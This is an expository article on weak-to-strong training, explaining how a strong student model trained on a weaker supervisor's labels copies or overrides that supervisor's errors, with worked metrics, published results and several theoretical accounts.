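# When strong students override or copy their weak supervisors' errors in weak-to-strong training

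## Weak-to-strong training and how copied errors are measured

Weak-to-strong training finetunes a capable language model, the strong student, on labels from a less capable model, the weak supervisor. Finetuning means training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. Some of the supervisor's labels are wrong, including some that the student could have gotten right on its own. On new inputs, the student may copy the supervisor's kind of mistake, or it may override the supervisor by giving the right answer where the supervisor gives a wrong one.

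In December 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced the setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) as a stand-in for a problem that did not yet exist. People steer today's models by rating their outputs, which works only as long as they can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so the researchers put a small model (the supervisor) in place of the human and a large model (the student) in place of the superhuman one. The tasks have true labels, so an experimenter can check what the student learned from the supervisor's false ones.

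### The three training runs

The experimenters split a dataset in half, keeping related items, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. They finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of one half. Its predictions for the other half are the weak labels. Because the supervisor has never trained on that second half, the weak labels contain the mistakes it makes on unfamiliar inputs. For language tasks, the weak labels are class probabilities (soft labels), such as 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect", while for chess each label is a single predicted move (a hard label).

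The experimenters then finetune the student, a large pretrained model, on the weak labels. In the third run, they finetune the same pretrained model on true labels. The third model's score, called the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the student could do on the task with accurate supervision.

Burns and colleagues call the plain form of the second run naive finetuning. It rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. A student that did this perfectly would reproduce its supervisor, including the mistakes, but students often do better than that, and this finding needs explaining.

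Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. They used three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, each converted to a two-class question and approximately balanced, so that guessing scores 50%.
- Chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best move in a position. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles, the student on another 50,000, and the test set held 5,000.
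- Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The data came from OpenAI's own training of ChatGPT.

### Performance gap recovered

The standard score for a student is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reaches the ceiling. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiments with open models, pointed out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly gets a PGR of 0. Because the score comes from a separate test set, such a student has learned to predict the supervisor's mistakes on inputs it has never seen, which is different from memorising training examples.

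PGR measures each student against its own ceiling, so it can rank two students in the opposite order from their accuracy. In a small image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise simple classifiers built on top of two stronger vision models. The student built on the stronger model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. The other reached 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was about 58%.

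The main results for naive finetuning are now nearly three years old, and they varied a great deal by task. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. PGR rose with the size of both models and was often above 50% for the largest students, though the median was only about 25% when the largest student was paired with the very smallest supervisor. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given chess supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. On reward modelling, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The student still beat its supervisor in nearly every setting.

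That last result has held up. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where the models did not already score almost perfectly. Its standard recipe included the confidence loss, an added training term that reinforces the student's own predictions, so this was not quite a replication of naive finetuning. It also scored the models by ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks correct items above incorrect ones, rather than accuracy.

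In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered on 20 April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that most of their baseline methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. Two of the researchers, working at Anthropic, spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached only 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data in five days. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and when the researchers applied one of the leading methods in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was within noise.

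### Splitting the test set by the supervisor's mistakes

PGR is a net figure, and students with very different habits can share it. To see how much copying goes on, one has to split the test inputs by whether the supervisor is right. For a task with two classes three numbers are enough:

- *w* is the supervisor's accuracy.
- *c* is the rate at which the student agrees with the supervisor on inputs where the supervisor is right.
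- *e* is the error-copying rate, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats.

Take the inputs where the supervisor is right, a share *w* of the total. The student is right on these exactly when it agrees, which contributes *wc* to its accuracy. On the remaining share, 1 − *w*, the supervisor is wrong. With only two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be giving the right one, and this contributes (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*). Agreement, the share of all test inputs on which the two models give the same answer, has the same first term, but its second term counts the copied errors. So:

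accuracy = *wc* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)

agreement = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*e*

accuracy − agreement = (1 − *w*)(1 − 2*e*)

The last line does not depend on *c*, so agreement is lower than accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. On a two-class task, random guessing would also repeat half of the errors, so an error-copying rate above 0.5 means the student does worse than chance on the inputs its supervisor gets wrong.

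Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 0.90, and the student keeps 95% of the supervisor's correct answers.

| | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student repeats 60% of the errors (*e* = 0.6) | 0.785 | 0.845 | 0.425 |
| Student repeats 30% of the errors (*e* = 0.3) | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.875 |

The student in the upper row copies most of its supervisor's mistakes and still recovers over 40% of the gap, so a respectable PGR is compatible with heavy imitation. A student with *c* = 1 would have the same PGR if it repeated about 72% of the errors. PGR alone therefore cannot show how much a student copies.

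Subtracting *w* from the accuracy formula gives the student's gain over its supervisor:

gain = (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) − *w*(1 − *c*)

The first term is the share of test inputs on which the student corrects the supervisor's error, and the second is the share on which it makes a new mistake where the supervisor was right. In the upper row, the student corrects errors on 12% of test inputs and makes new mistakes on 3.5%, for a gain of 8.5 points. In the lower row, it corrects errors on 21% and makes new mistakes on the same 3.5%, for a gain of 17.5 points. With these numbers, the student would beat its supervisor as long as it repeated fewer than about 88% of the supervisor's errors.

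The two terms add up to the total disagreement between the models. If the student made no new mistakes, its gain would equal its disagreement with the supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) reached a related theoretical result in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where the student's gain scales with its disagreement with the supervisor. In classification, the relation must account for new mistakes, since a student can also disagree with a correct label.

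### Reading agreement figures

The identity lets readers calculate the error-copying rate from published values of *w*, student accuracy and agreement. Agreement and *w* alone give a lower bound, because a student that agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right must be repeating some errors. Burns and colleagues found that, with naive finetuning, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. In a few settings, the confidence loss brought agreement below the student's accuracy, which on a two-class task means the error-copying rate is below one half.

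A chess puzzle has many possible moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and choose a different wrong one. If it does so on a share *d* of the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy on those inputs is 1 − *e* − *d*, and a low error-copying rate *e* no longer implies a high rate of overrides.

A student can also repeat a supervisor's error without copying it. Some questions are hard for both models, and on a two-class task, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. In the example above, a ceiling model with an accuracy of 0.90 that is right on 95% of the inputs the supervisor gets right would share about 22% of the supervisor's errors, despite never having been trained on weak labels. Compared with that baseline, an error-copying rate of 0.3 indicates close to no copying, while a rate of 0.6 indicates a lot.

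Raw agreement has the same weakness, since two accurate models will often agree even if neither has learned from the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of inputs by chance. They build on a measure that takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two accuracies, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. For the students in the table, this measure is about 0.60 for the heavy copier and 0.30 for the light one.

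Goel and colleagues also split the test inputs by whether the ceiling model is right, which separates errors the student could have avoided from those it might have made anyway. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student was right on 71.9% of the inputs where the ceiling model was right and the supervisor was wrong, so it repeated about 28% of the avoidable errors. These runs used the confidence loss, and naive finetuning may well produce more copying.

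The same split shows that the ceiling is not a strict upper limit, so a PGR above 1 is possible in principle. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, below chance but well above zero. The student evidently picked up some correct answers that finetuning on true labels had not elicited.

### Three views of why students override errors

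None of these measures explains why a student trained to match its supervisor departs from it, mostly toward correct answers. Researchers have offered three explanations.

One explanation for weak-to-strong generalization is that the student already learned the answer during pretraining and the weak labels only draw it out. Burns and colleagues favoured this explanation, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) turns it into a mathematical model.

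Another explanation places the cause in the supervisor's errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student cannot fit these errors without making further errors elsewhere. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) describe a student that inherits the parts of the error it can represent and may filter out the rest.

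The third view is that students imitate their supervisors by default and override their errors only while training data are limited. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that fitting the weak labels with unlimited data should drive PGR to zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also cites experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

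## The view that students override errors because they already know the answer

Burns and colleagues favoured the view that weak labels only have to identify which of the student's existing skills it should use. For example, a large pretrained model can already tell a positive film review from a negative one, and a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell, at least to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked.

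Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews accurately except for sarcastic ones, which it labels by their literal wording. Most of its labels match a distinction between praise and complaint that the student learned in pretraining, so the student can fit them with a small adjustment. To fit the sarcastic reviews as well, the student would have to learn an extra rule that contradicts what it has already learned about sarcasm. An untrained network would not have this conflict because it has learned nothing about sarcasm.

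Identifying a task also takes far fewer labels than teaching one. If the student had 1,000 unrelated ways of sorting reviews into two classes, and the labels were right 70% of the time, with random errors, each label would carry about 0.12 bits of information about the intended sorting. Choosing among 1,000 options takes about 10 bits, so on the order of 100 labels would be enough, even though about 30 of them would be wrong.

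The argument depends on the task being salient, meaning easy to draw out of what the pretrained model already represents. Burns and colleagues looked for salience in three ways.

### Prompting instead of training

If a task is salient to a model, the model should be able to do it with little or no training. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers compared finetuning on true labels with zero-shot prompts, which only describe the task, and five-shot prompts, which also include five labelled examples. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply as models got larger. For the largest models, five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks. Five examples cannot teach a model science or reading comprehension, so these models must already have had most of the relevant knowledge.

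The researchers then used the supervisor's labels in the five-shot prompts. Accuracy was lower than with true labels, so the wrong labels still did some harm. But for the largest students, these prompts matched or beat naive finetuning on labels from the same supervisor. This result is easier to explain if the labels mainly identify the task than if they teach it.

However, the knowledge needed for these tasks may be unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that simple science questions like those in one of their datasets had appeared in the pretraining data in some form. They called this pretraining leakage and suspected it helped prompting more than finetuning. A superhuman model might know things that no human ever wrote down, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

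Their image experiment partly addresses this worry. The two vision models that learned from AlexNet's labels were pretrained without class labels, and both still outperformed AlexNet. A student can therefore override errors on a task whose answers it has never seen, provided pretraining gave it suitable features.

However, training on a weak supervisor's labels can make a student worse even when it already knows the answer. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors performed worse than they had before this training.

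### Making a task more salient

Naive finetuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modelling. To make the task more salient, the researchers first trained the student to predict the prompts and replies in the chat data, before it saw any weak labels. They left out the human preferences between replies and included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal which ones people preferred.

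This step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the increase does not come only from comparing a better student with an old ceiling. When they also used the true labels to choose the best point to stop training, which is possible only in an experiment, PGR reached about 30–40%.

This test comes closest of the three to isolating salience, because the supervisor and its mistakes stayed the same while the student changed. The changed student recovered more of the gap. One weakness is that some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the text may have leaked some information about what good replies look like, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged.

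### Reading the right answer from inside the student

The third test used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and computes a weighted sum of them, while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe can predict the right answer, the model represents that answer in an easily readable form. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of activations and averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks:

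| Training of the large model | How the researchers got the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | Probe trained on true labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels | Probe trained on true labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on true labels | The model's own output | 82% |

Both probes were trained on true labels, so the 6-point difference between them comes from finetuning the model on weak labels. Although some of the weak labels were wrong, this finetuning made the right answers easier for a probe to extract, and closed 60% of the gap between the base model's probe and full finetuning on true labels.

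The 78% probe also did noticeably better than the outputs of naively finetuned students. On some inputs, then, the student's output was wrong even though a simple classifier could get the right answer from its activations. A student that copies an error may therefore still represent the right answer. Burns and colleagues compared this with an earlier finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that models finetuned on biased labels can give very biased outputs and still represent the intended concept well.

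This supports the idea that weak labels draw out existing knowledge, but it also shows that a student can have knowledge without using it. The student's final layer may contain both the true answer and a good prediction of the supervisor's label, and finetuning rewards the student for outputting the predicted label. The probe avoids this problem only because it learns from true labels. Someone with only weak labels would not know which of the two signals to read, so methods that try to use the student's own beliefs have to find a way to tell them apart.

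None of the changes EleutherAI tried to ordinary weak-to-strong training gave consistent improvements, so it suggested that this training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these language tasks. The probe result is evidence against this, but the two groups used different models. EleutherAI also noted that its negative results might not hold for students larger than its 8-billion-parameter model.

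### A Bayesian reading

EleutherAI also described the salience view in Bayesian terms. Regularisation, which penalises a model for complicated solutions, often has the same effect as starting with a prior that favours simple ones. Pretraining might similarly give the student a prior that favours the truth. The weak labels are evidence for the supervisor's rule instead, because they are the supervisor's own predictions and so fit its rule better than they fit the truth. What the student learns depends on how strong the prior is relative to this evidence.

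A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the student has only two hypotheses, that the labels follow the truth and that they follow the supervisor's rule. Under either one, a random 20% of labels are flipped. The student's prior odds are e^50 to 1 in favour of the truth.

When the truth and the supervisor's rule give the same answer, the label is equally likely under both hypotheses and the odds stay the same. When they differ, the supervisor's label has a probability of 0.8 under the supervisor's rule and 0.2 under the truth. Each contradicting label therefore divides the odds on the truth by 4, which lowers their logarithm by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of inputs, then after *n* examples:

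log odds on the truth = 50 − 0.3 × *n* × 1.39

About 36 contradicting labels cancel the prior, and the student sees that many in about 120 examples. The odds are still about e^25 to 1 in favour of the truth after 60 examples, but about e^25 to 1 against it after 180.

Different numbers would delay or hasten the crossover but not prevent it. Squaring the prior odds, to e^100, delays it to about 240 examples, and an assumed flip rate of 40% delays it to about 410. The Bayesian account explains why a student resists errors at first, but it also predicts that enough data will always lead the student to imitate the supervisor, as long as the student gives the supervisor's rule some initial probability and expects most labels to be right.

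Taken literally, the view that students override errors because they already know the answer predicts that they will start copying errors much too early. A training set of 4,000 examples with a 30% error rate contains 1,200 labels that contradict the correct answers, enough to overcome any prior odds in favor of those answers below about e^1,660. Yet students trained on thousands of weak labels still beat their supervisors. Finetuning may not weigh evidence as Bayes' rule does. Or the supervisor's rule may be too irregular for the student to treat as a single hypothesis, in which case the structure of the errors matters as much as the student's prior.

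The student's prior also may not favour the truth. EleutherAI pointed out that a student repeatedly retrained on its own answers might drift towards whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. Burns and colleagues raised a related concern about human supervisors, which is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so human judgement, including its mistakes, could be highly salient to them. In the Bayesian picture, the supervisor's rule would then have much higher prior odds than in experiments where one language model supervises another.

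### Pretraining as a starting point

Two theories from 2026 treat the student's prior knowledge as the starting point for finetuning. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, each task corresponds to one direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pretraining has narrowed the possible directions to a subspace of *s* dimensions, and the student uses the weak labels to find the right one. The number of training steps this takes grows as *s*^1.5 and does not depend on *d*, apart from logarithmic factors. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 steps.

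This captures the idea that a few labels can be enough to identify a task. However, the theorem only guarantees that the student's error falls to roughly the level of the supervisor's. It explains how a student can learn quickly from a weak supervisor, but not how the student can be right where the supervisor is wrong.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes up that second question. In its theory, every model is a direction in *d*-dimensional space. The model answers an input by summing the input's *d* numbers, weighted by the direction's coordinates, and applying a fixed nonlinear function *f* to the sum. One direction gives the true answers, and the supervisor has a somewhat different one. The correlation between two directions is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The student trains on the supervisor's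 answers, one new input at a time, and succeeds if its average error against the true answers ends up below the supervisor's.

Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs vary most. The student starts from that direction. PCA cannot determine its sign, meaning which of the two opposite ways it should point, so the student picks the sign that fits the weak labels better. The labels therefore select between options that pretraining has already supplied, as in the salience view.

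Without pretraining, the student starts in a random direction, whose correlation with the truth is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.01 when *d* is 10,000. The theory assumes that *f* has no overall linear or quadratic trend, which makes the task hard, and that the number of training examples grows only in proportion to *d*. Under these conditions, a randomly initialised student makes essentially no progress as *d* becomes large, even with true labels. It therefore does worse than any supervisor that is correlated with the truth.

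A good start changes this. Let *r* be the student's distance from the true direction, μ the curvature of the loss around the truth, and φ the largest bias that the supervisor's errors can add to the training gradient. Yao and colleagues prove that in a region around the truth:

average pull towards the truth ≥ μ*r* − φ

Only the first term grows with distance. When *r* is greater than φ/μ, the pull towards the truth is stronger than the bias, so training on the supervisor's labels brings the student closer to the right answer. At smaller distances, the supervisor's errors can outweigh that pull.

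The main theorem follows the student through training. It needs four further conditions:

- The special direction in the inputs stands out enough for PCA to detect it.
- That direction is close enough to the truth to place the student inside the region.
- The supervisor's bias φ is small compared with the curvature μ.
- The training steps are small enough to keep the student from jumping out of the region.

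The theorem then bounds the student's expected squared distance from the truth after *T* steps, leaving out a term that vanishes as *d* grows:

squared distance ≤ *a* × *D*₀ + (1 − *a*) × *D*∞

Here *D*₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and *D*∞ is a floor. The weight *a* starts at 1 and shrinks with every step, so the bound moves from *D*₀ towards *D*∞, and the student improves and then levels off short of the truth. Part of the floor comes from the randomness of training on single examples. The rest, 2φ²/μ², comes from the supervisor's errors, so halving the supervisor's bias cuts this part to a quarter.

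The guarantee covers a very small region. For three example functions, Yao and colleagues calculated a worst-case radius of 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the true direction, so the proof applies only to students that pretraining has already brought very close to that direction. Their simulations suggest that the real region extends to about 50 degrees. The theorem also does not directly compare the student with its supervisor. Yao and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor cannot be relied on to lie inside the region, but they do not prove that it lies outside.

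### What the simulations and checkpoints add

Yao and colleagues ran simulations with 200 dimensions and a supervisor whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. After 30 training steps, students beat the supervisor only if the direction from pretraining was aligned closely enough with the truth. This follows partly from the set-up, because a student that starts with a correlation above 0.5 is closer to the truth than its supervisor before it trains on any labels.

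In a more informative simulation, a student that started with an alignment of only 0.4, and a larger error than the supervisor's, still beat the supervisor when the learning rate was in a suitable range. This is possible because, if the student and the supervisor err in unrelated directions, the direction halfway between them has an alignment of about 0.58 with the truth, which is higher than the student's 0.4 or the supervisor's 0.5. A student moving from its own direction towards the supervisor's can therefore pass closer to the truth than either.

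The same argument suggests that the student should get worse again if training continues, and something like this happened in a longer, 2,000-step simulation. Students with good starts improved quickly, levelled off and then slowly slipped back towards the supervisor's level, even though the model was built to show the benefits of pretraining. The theorem's bound only falls and flattens, so it does not describe this last phase. Yao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to the supervisor's errors.

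They also tested real language models, using as students saved copies, or checkpoints, from different stages of pretraining. The 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B were supervised by models of about 1 billion parameters. Each student trained once through 4,000 weakly labelled examples of chat preferences, on either helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 or so for Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Later ones beat it, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated.

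This shows that students need a certain amount of pretraining, but not why. An early checkpoint of a large model may be less capable than a finished small one, and so not a strong student. Pretraining could also help by making the supervisor's errors harder to fit. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not show how the student answers on the inputs that its supervisor gets wrong.

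Yao and colleagues found a closer link to salience by training linear probes on the same checkpoints. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained between 44% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, while the models' pretraining loss explained 26% to 45%. Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases and practically equal to loss in the fourth. However, the paper describes the students as linear output layers on top of a frozen network. If so, they were very similar to the probes, and we would expect the accuracies of the two to be strongly correlated.

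### Theories that do without pretraining

In several other theories, students outperform their supervisors without pretraining. Yao and colleagues cite a proof by Medvedev and colleagues that, in networks with random features, a larger student beats its supervisor if its training stops early enough. Other proofs rely on stronger regularisation, or on a larger student that can represent patterns its supervisor cannot. According to Yao and colleagues, such students learn the consistent structure in the data before the sparser errors in the labels.

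They see no contradiction with their own theory, because the other proofs show that the effect is possible without pretraining, while they argue that pretraining is what makes it reliable in large language models. But their proof that random starts fail applies only to tasks with no linear or quadratic trend. This excludes functions such as ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, because ReLU has a linear trend. The theory therefore shows that pretraining is necessary for one class of hard tasks, and it is still an assumption that the tasks in language-model experiments belong to that class. If a student with no prior knowledge can filter out some of its supervisor's errors, part of the explanation must lie in the nature of the errors and how easily the student can fit them.

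## The view that students override errors because the errors are hard to fit

A student may also override its supervisor because the supervisor's mistakes do not fit the patterns that the student can easily learn. If copying one wrong label would make the student disagree with several correct ones, training it to match the weak labels favours not copying the mistake. This can happen whether or not pretraining taught the student the right answer. It depends on which patterns the student's features can express and which of those it learns in training.

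### A two-word rule and two students

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews. Their supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. It leaves all other reviews unlabelled, and the student does not train on them. The rule would consistently mislabel glowing reviews of films about horrible crimes, so its errors are not random noise.

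A bag-of-words student classifies a review using only its word counts, with a weight for each word. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. These weights reproduce every weak label, so the student copies all of the rule's errors and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A penalty on large weights might lead it to a different solution, but the labels alone would not.

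Lang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This student could not match the two-word rule exactly. The results below are for reviews that the rule had labelled:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that are wrong | 11% | 33% |
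| Student disagrees with the weak label | 12% | 29% |
| Student is wrong | 4% | 35% |
| Error-copying rate (calculated) | about 14% | about 59% |

The last row comes from applying the relation between accuracy and agreement on two-class tasks to each class separately. It is a rough estimate because the student's figures are the worst of five training runs and may come from different runs.

On negative reviews, the student overrode most of the rule's errors. On positive reviews, it corrected the label on about 14% but made new mistakes on about 16%, so it did slightly worse than the rule. On reviews without a label, its error rate was at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

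### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

Lang and colleagues use neighbourhoods to explain why the student corrected one class and not the other. An input's neighbourhood is a set of related inputs, such as all fluent paraphrases of a review. If one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

A student has average-case robustness if it gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. It is η-robust at an input if the probability that a random neighbour gets a different answer is at most η. If a random input and a random neighbour of it get different answers 2% of the time, the student is 0.1-robust on at least 80% of inputs. Earlier theories of this kind mostly required η = 0, so no neighbour could get a different answer. Ordinary training does not produce models that reliable, but students still beat their supervisors.

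The bag-of-words student is not robust in this sense, because a paraphrase that replaces "horrible" with "incredible" flips its answer even if the meaning stays the same.

Expansion describes how inputs with correct labels connect to inputs with wrong ones. Within one class, call an input good if its weak label is right and bad if it is wrong. The data satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion if, for every set *U* that contains more than a share *q* of the good inputs:

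share of bad inputs with a neighbour in *U* > *c* × share of good inputs in *U*

A high *c* means that the bad inputs lie among the good ones rather than in a region of their own. The condition only has to hold for the sets that some possible student would produce by answering good inputs correctly and robustly.

Lang and colleagues estimated *c* by building neighbours for the mislabelled reviews. They paraphrased each review using neither of the two words, then had GPT-4 rewrite one sentence of the paraphrase to include the word that leads to the correct label. Checking all relevant sets is computationally intractable, so they retrained the student on many samples and took the lowest ratio they found. The estimate was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. The true values could be lower, since the search may have missed the set with the lowest ratio.

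### The pseudolabel-correction theorem

Lang and colleagues call the overriding of wrong weak labels "pseudolabel correction". The core of their theorem is easiest to understand for a student that always gives neighbours the same answer. Let α be the share of wrong weak labels in a class, *D* the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and *p* the share of good inputs that the student gets right.

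If *p* is greater than *q*, expansion guarantees that more than *cp* of the bad inputs have a neighbour that the student gets right. The student has to give those bad inputs the same, correct answer. Its error-copying rate *e* is therefore at most 1 − *cp*. On a two-class task, the relation between accuracy and agreement also gives:

student's error = *D* − α(1 − 2*e*)

Putting the limit on *e* into this equation yields:

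student's error ≤ *D* + α − 2α*cp*

The theorem also requires the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. If *D* is at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 and *q* is below ¾(1 − 2α), then *p* must be at least ¾, and the bound becomes:

student's error ≤ *D* + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

If the student is not perfectly robust, the bound gains another term, equal to 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of inputs where robustness fails. Those inputs also count against the student in the condition on *D*. The version for average-case robustness also needs a stronger form of expansion that still holds when a small share of the links between neighbours is ignored.

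Without the robustness term, the bound guarantees an improvement on the supervisor when *D* is below 1.5*c*α. The student disagreed with 12% of the labels for negative reviews, where this limit is about 14%, and 29% for positive reviews, where it is about 25%. The bound therefore guarantees improvement only for negative reviews, the class in which the student did correct the supervisor's errors. A tighter version of the bound gives maximum errors of 5% for negative reviews and 37% for positive reviews, close to the actual 4% and 35%.

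This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a student that gets paraphrases right will usually get the originals right too, and Lang and colleagues estimated *c* by checking trained students' answers on paraphrases of the mislabelled reviews. The check also needs true labels, and it covers only one dataset and one crude rule. It still shows how the proposed mechanism works, since the student overrode errors that had many correctly labelled neighbours.

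The theorem assumes that α is below one half in every class. If the supervisor mislabels most positive reviews, a student that treats similar reviews alike will spread the error.

### Inputs that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) apply expansion to data whose inputs can contain an easy pattern and a hard pattern. They assume that both models can use the easy pattern but only the student can use the hard one. The supervisor is accurate wherever the easy pattern is present and unreliable elsewhere.

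The student becomes better than its supervisor by learning from inputs that contain both patterns. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn from the labels how the hard pattern relates to the answer. The student can then correctly label inputs that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor makes most of its errors. In the film example, a review might contain "incredible" along with subtler signs of praise. From many such reviews, a student could learn that the subtler signs also mean approval.

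Shin and colleagues call the share of inputs with both patterns the overlap density. Their theorem has the same form as the bound above, with the good inputs drawn from the overlap and the bad inputs from those with only the hard pattern. In a synthetic experiment, they found three regimes as the overlap grew. When very few inputs overlapped, the student learned the hard pattern poorly and sometimes lost accuracy on easy inputs as well. With more overlap, the student's accuracy rose steeply. Eventually it approached the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. Adding overlapping inputs made little difference to the supervisor.

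Real data do not come with these patterns marked, so Shin and colleagues treat inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence as containing only the hard pattern. Among the remaining inputs, they count those whose features resemble that group's as overlap. They report that when they finetuned language models, the student's gains tracked this estimated overlap density. If they are right, two datasets on which a supervisor is equally accurate can lead to very different amounts of copying.

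### The misfit theorem

Some errors are hard to fit for a simpler reason, which is that no setting of the student's parameters reproduces them. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* works this case out for regression, where models predict numbers and error means the average squared difference from the truth. It makes three assumptions:

- The student ends up with the smallest squared error on the weak labels that it can achieve.
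- The functions it can learn form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also a function it can learn.
- The true function is in this set.

Under these assumptions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the supervisor.

The proof is geometric. Treat each function as a point, and let the squared distance |*a* − *b*|² between two points be the average squared difference between their predictions. Training takes the student to *s*, the point in its set that is nearest to the supervisor *g*. The truth *f* is in the set, so by convexity the whole line from *s* to *f* is too. Moving a small fraction *t* along this line cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor, because *s* is already the nearest point. Writing ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ for the average product of two functions:

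|*g* − *s*|² ≤ |*g* − *s*|² − 2*t*⟨*g* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ + *t*²|*f* − *s*|²

Cancelling the common term, dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to zero shows that ⟨*g* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ is at most zero. Seen from the student, then, the supervisor and the truth lie at least 90 degrees apart. The supervisor's error is:

|*g* − *f*|² = |*g* − *s*|² + |*s* − *f*|² − 2⟨*g* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩

The last term is never negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, which proves the theorem.

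Suppose *x* and *z* are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The truth is 3*x*, the supervisor predicts 2*x* + 2*z*, and the student can use only *x*. The supervisor's mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student matches the supervisor most closely by predicting 2*x*, which leaves a misfit of 4 with the supervisor and an error of 1 against the truth. The student therefore copies all of the supervisor's error in *x* and none of its error in *z*.

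If the student has access to *z*, it can still represent the truth, but it can also represent the supervisor exactly. Because only the weak labels guide its training, it learns 2*x* + 2*z*, with zero misfit and an error of 5.

The researchers also proved a looser version for cases where the truth lies slightly outside the student's set or the student sees limited data. In experiments with small neural networks, the student's gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, and the pattern was similar for predictions of molecular properties and school essay scores. But the looser version can be very loose. On one molecular dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89 for the best student, whose actual error was 1.39.

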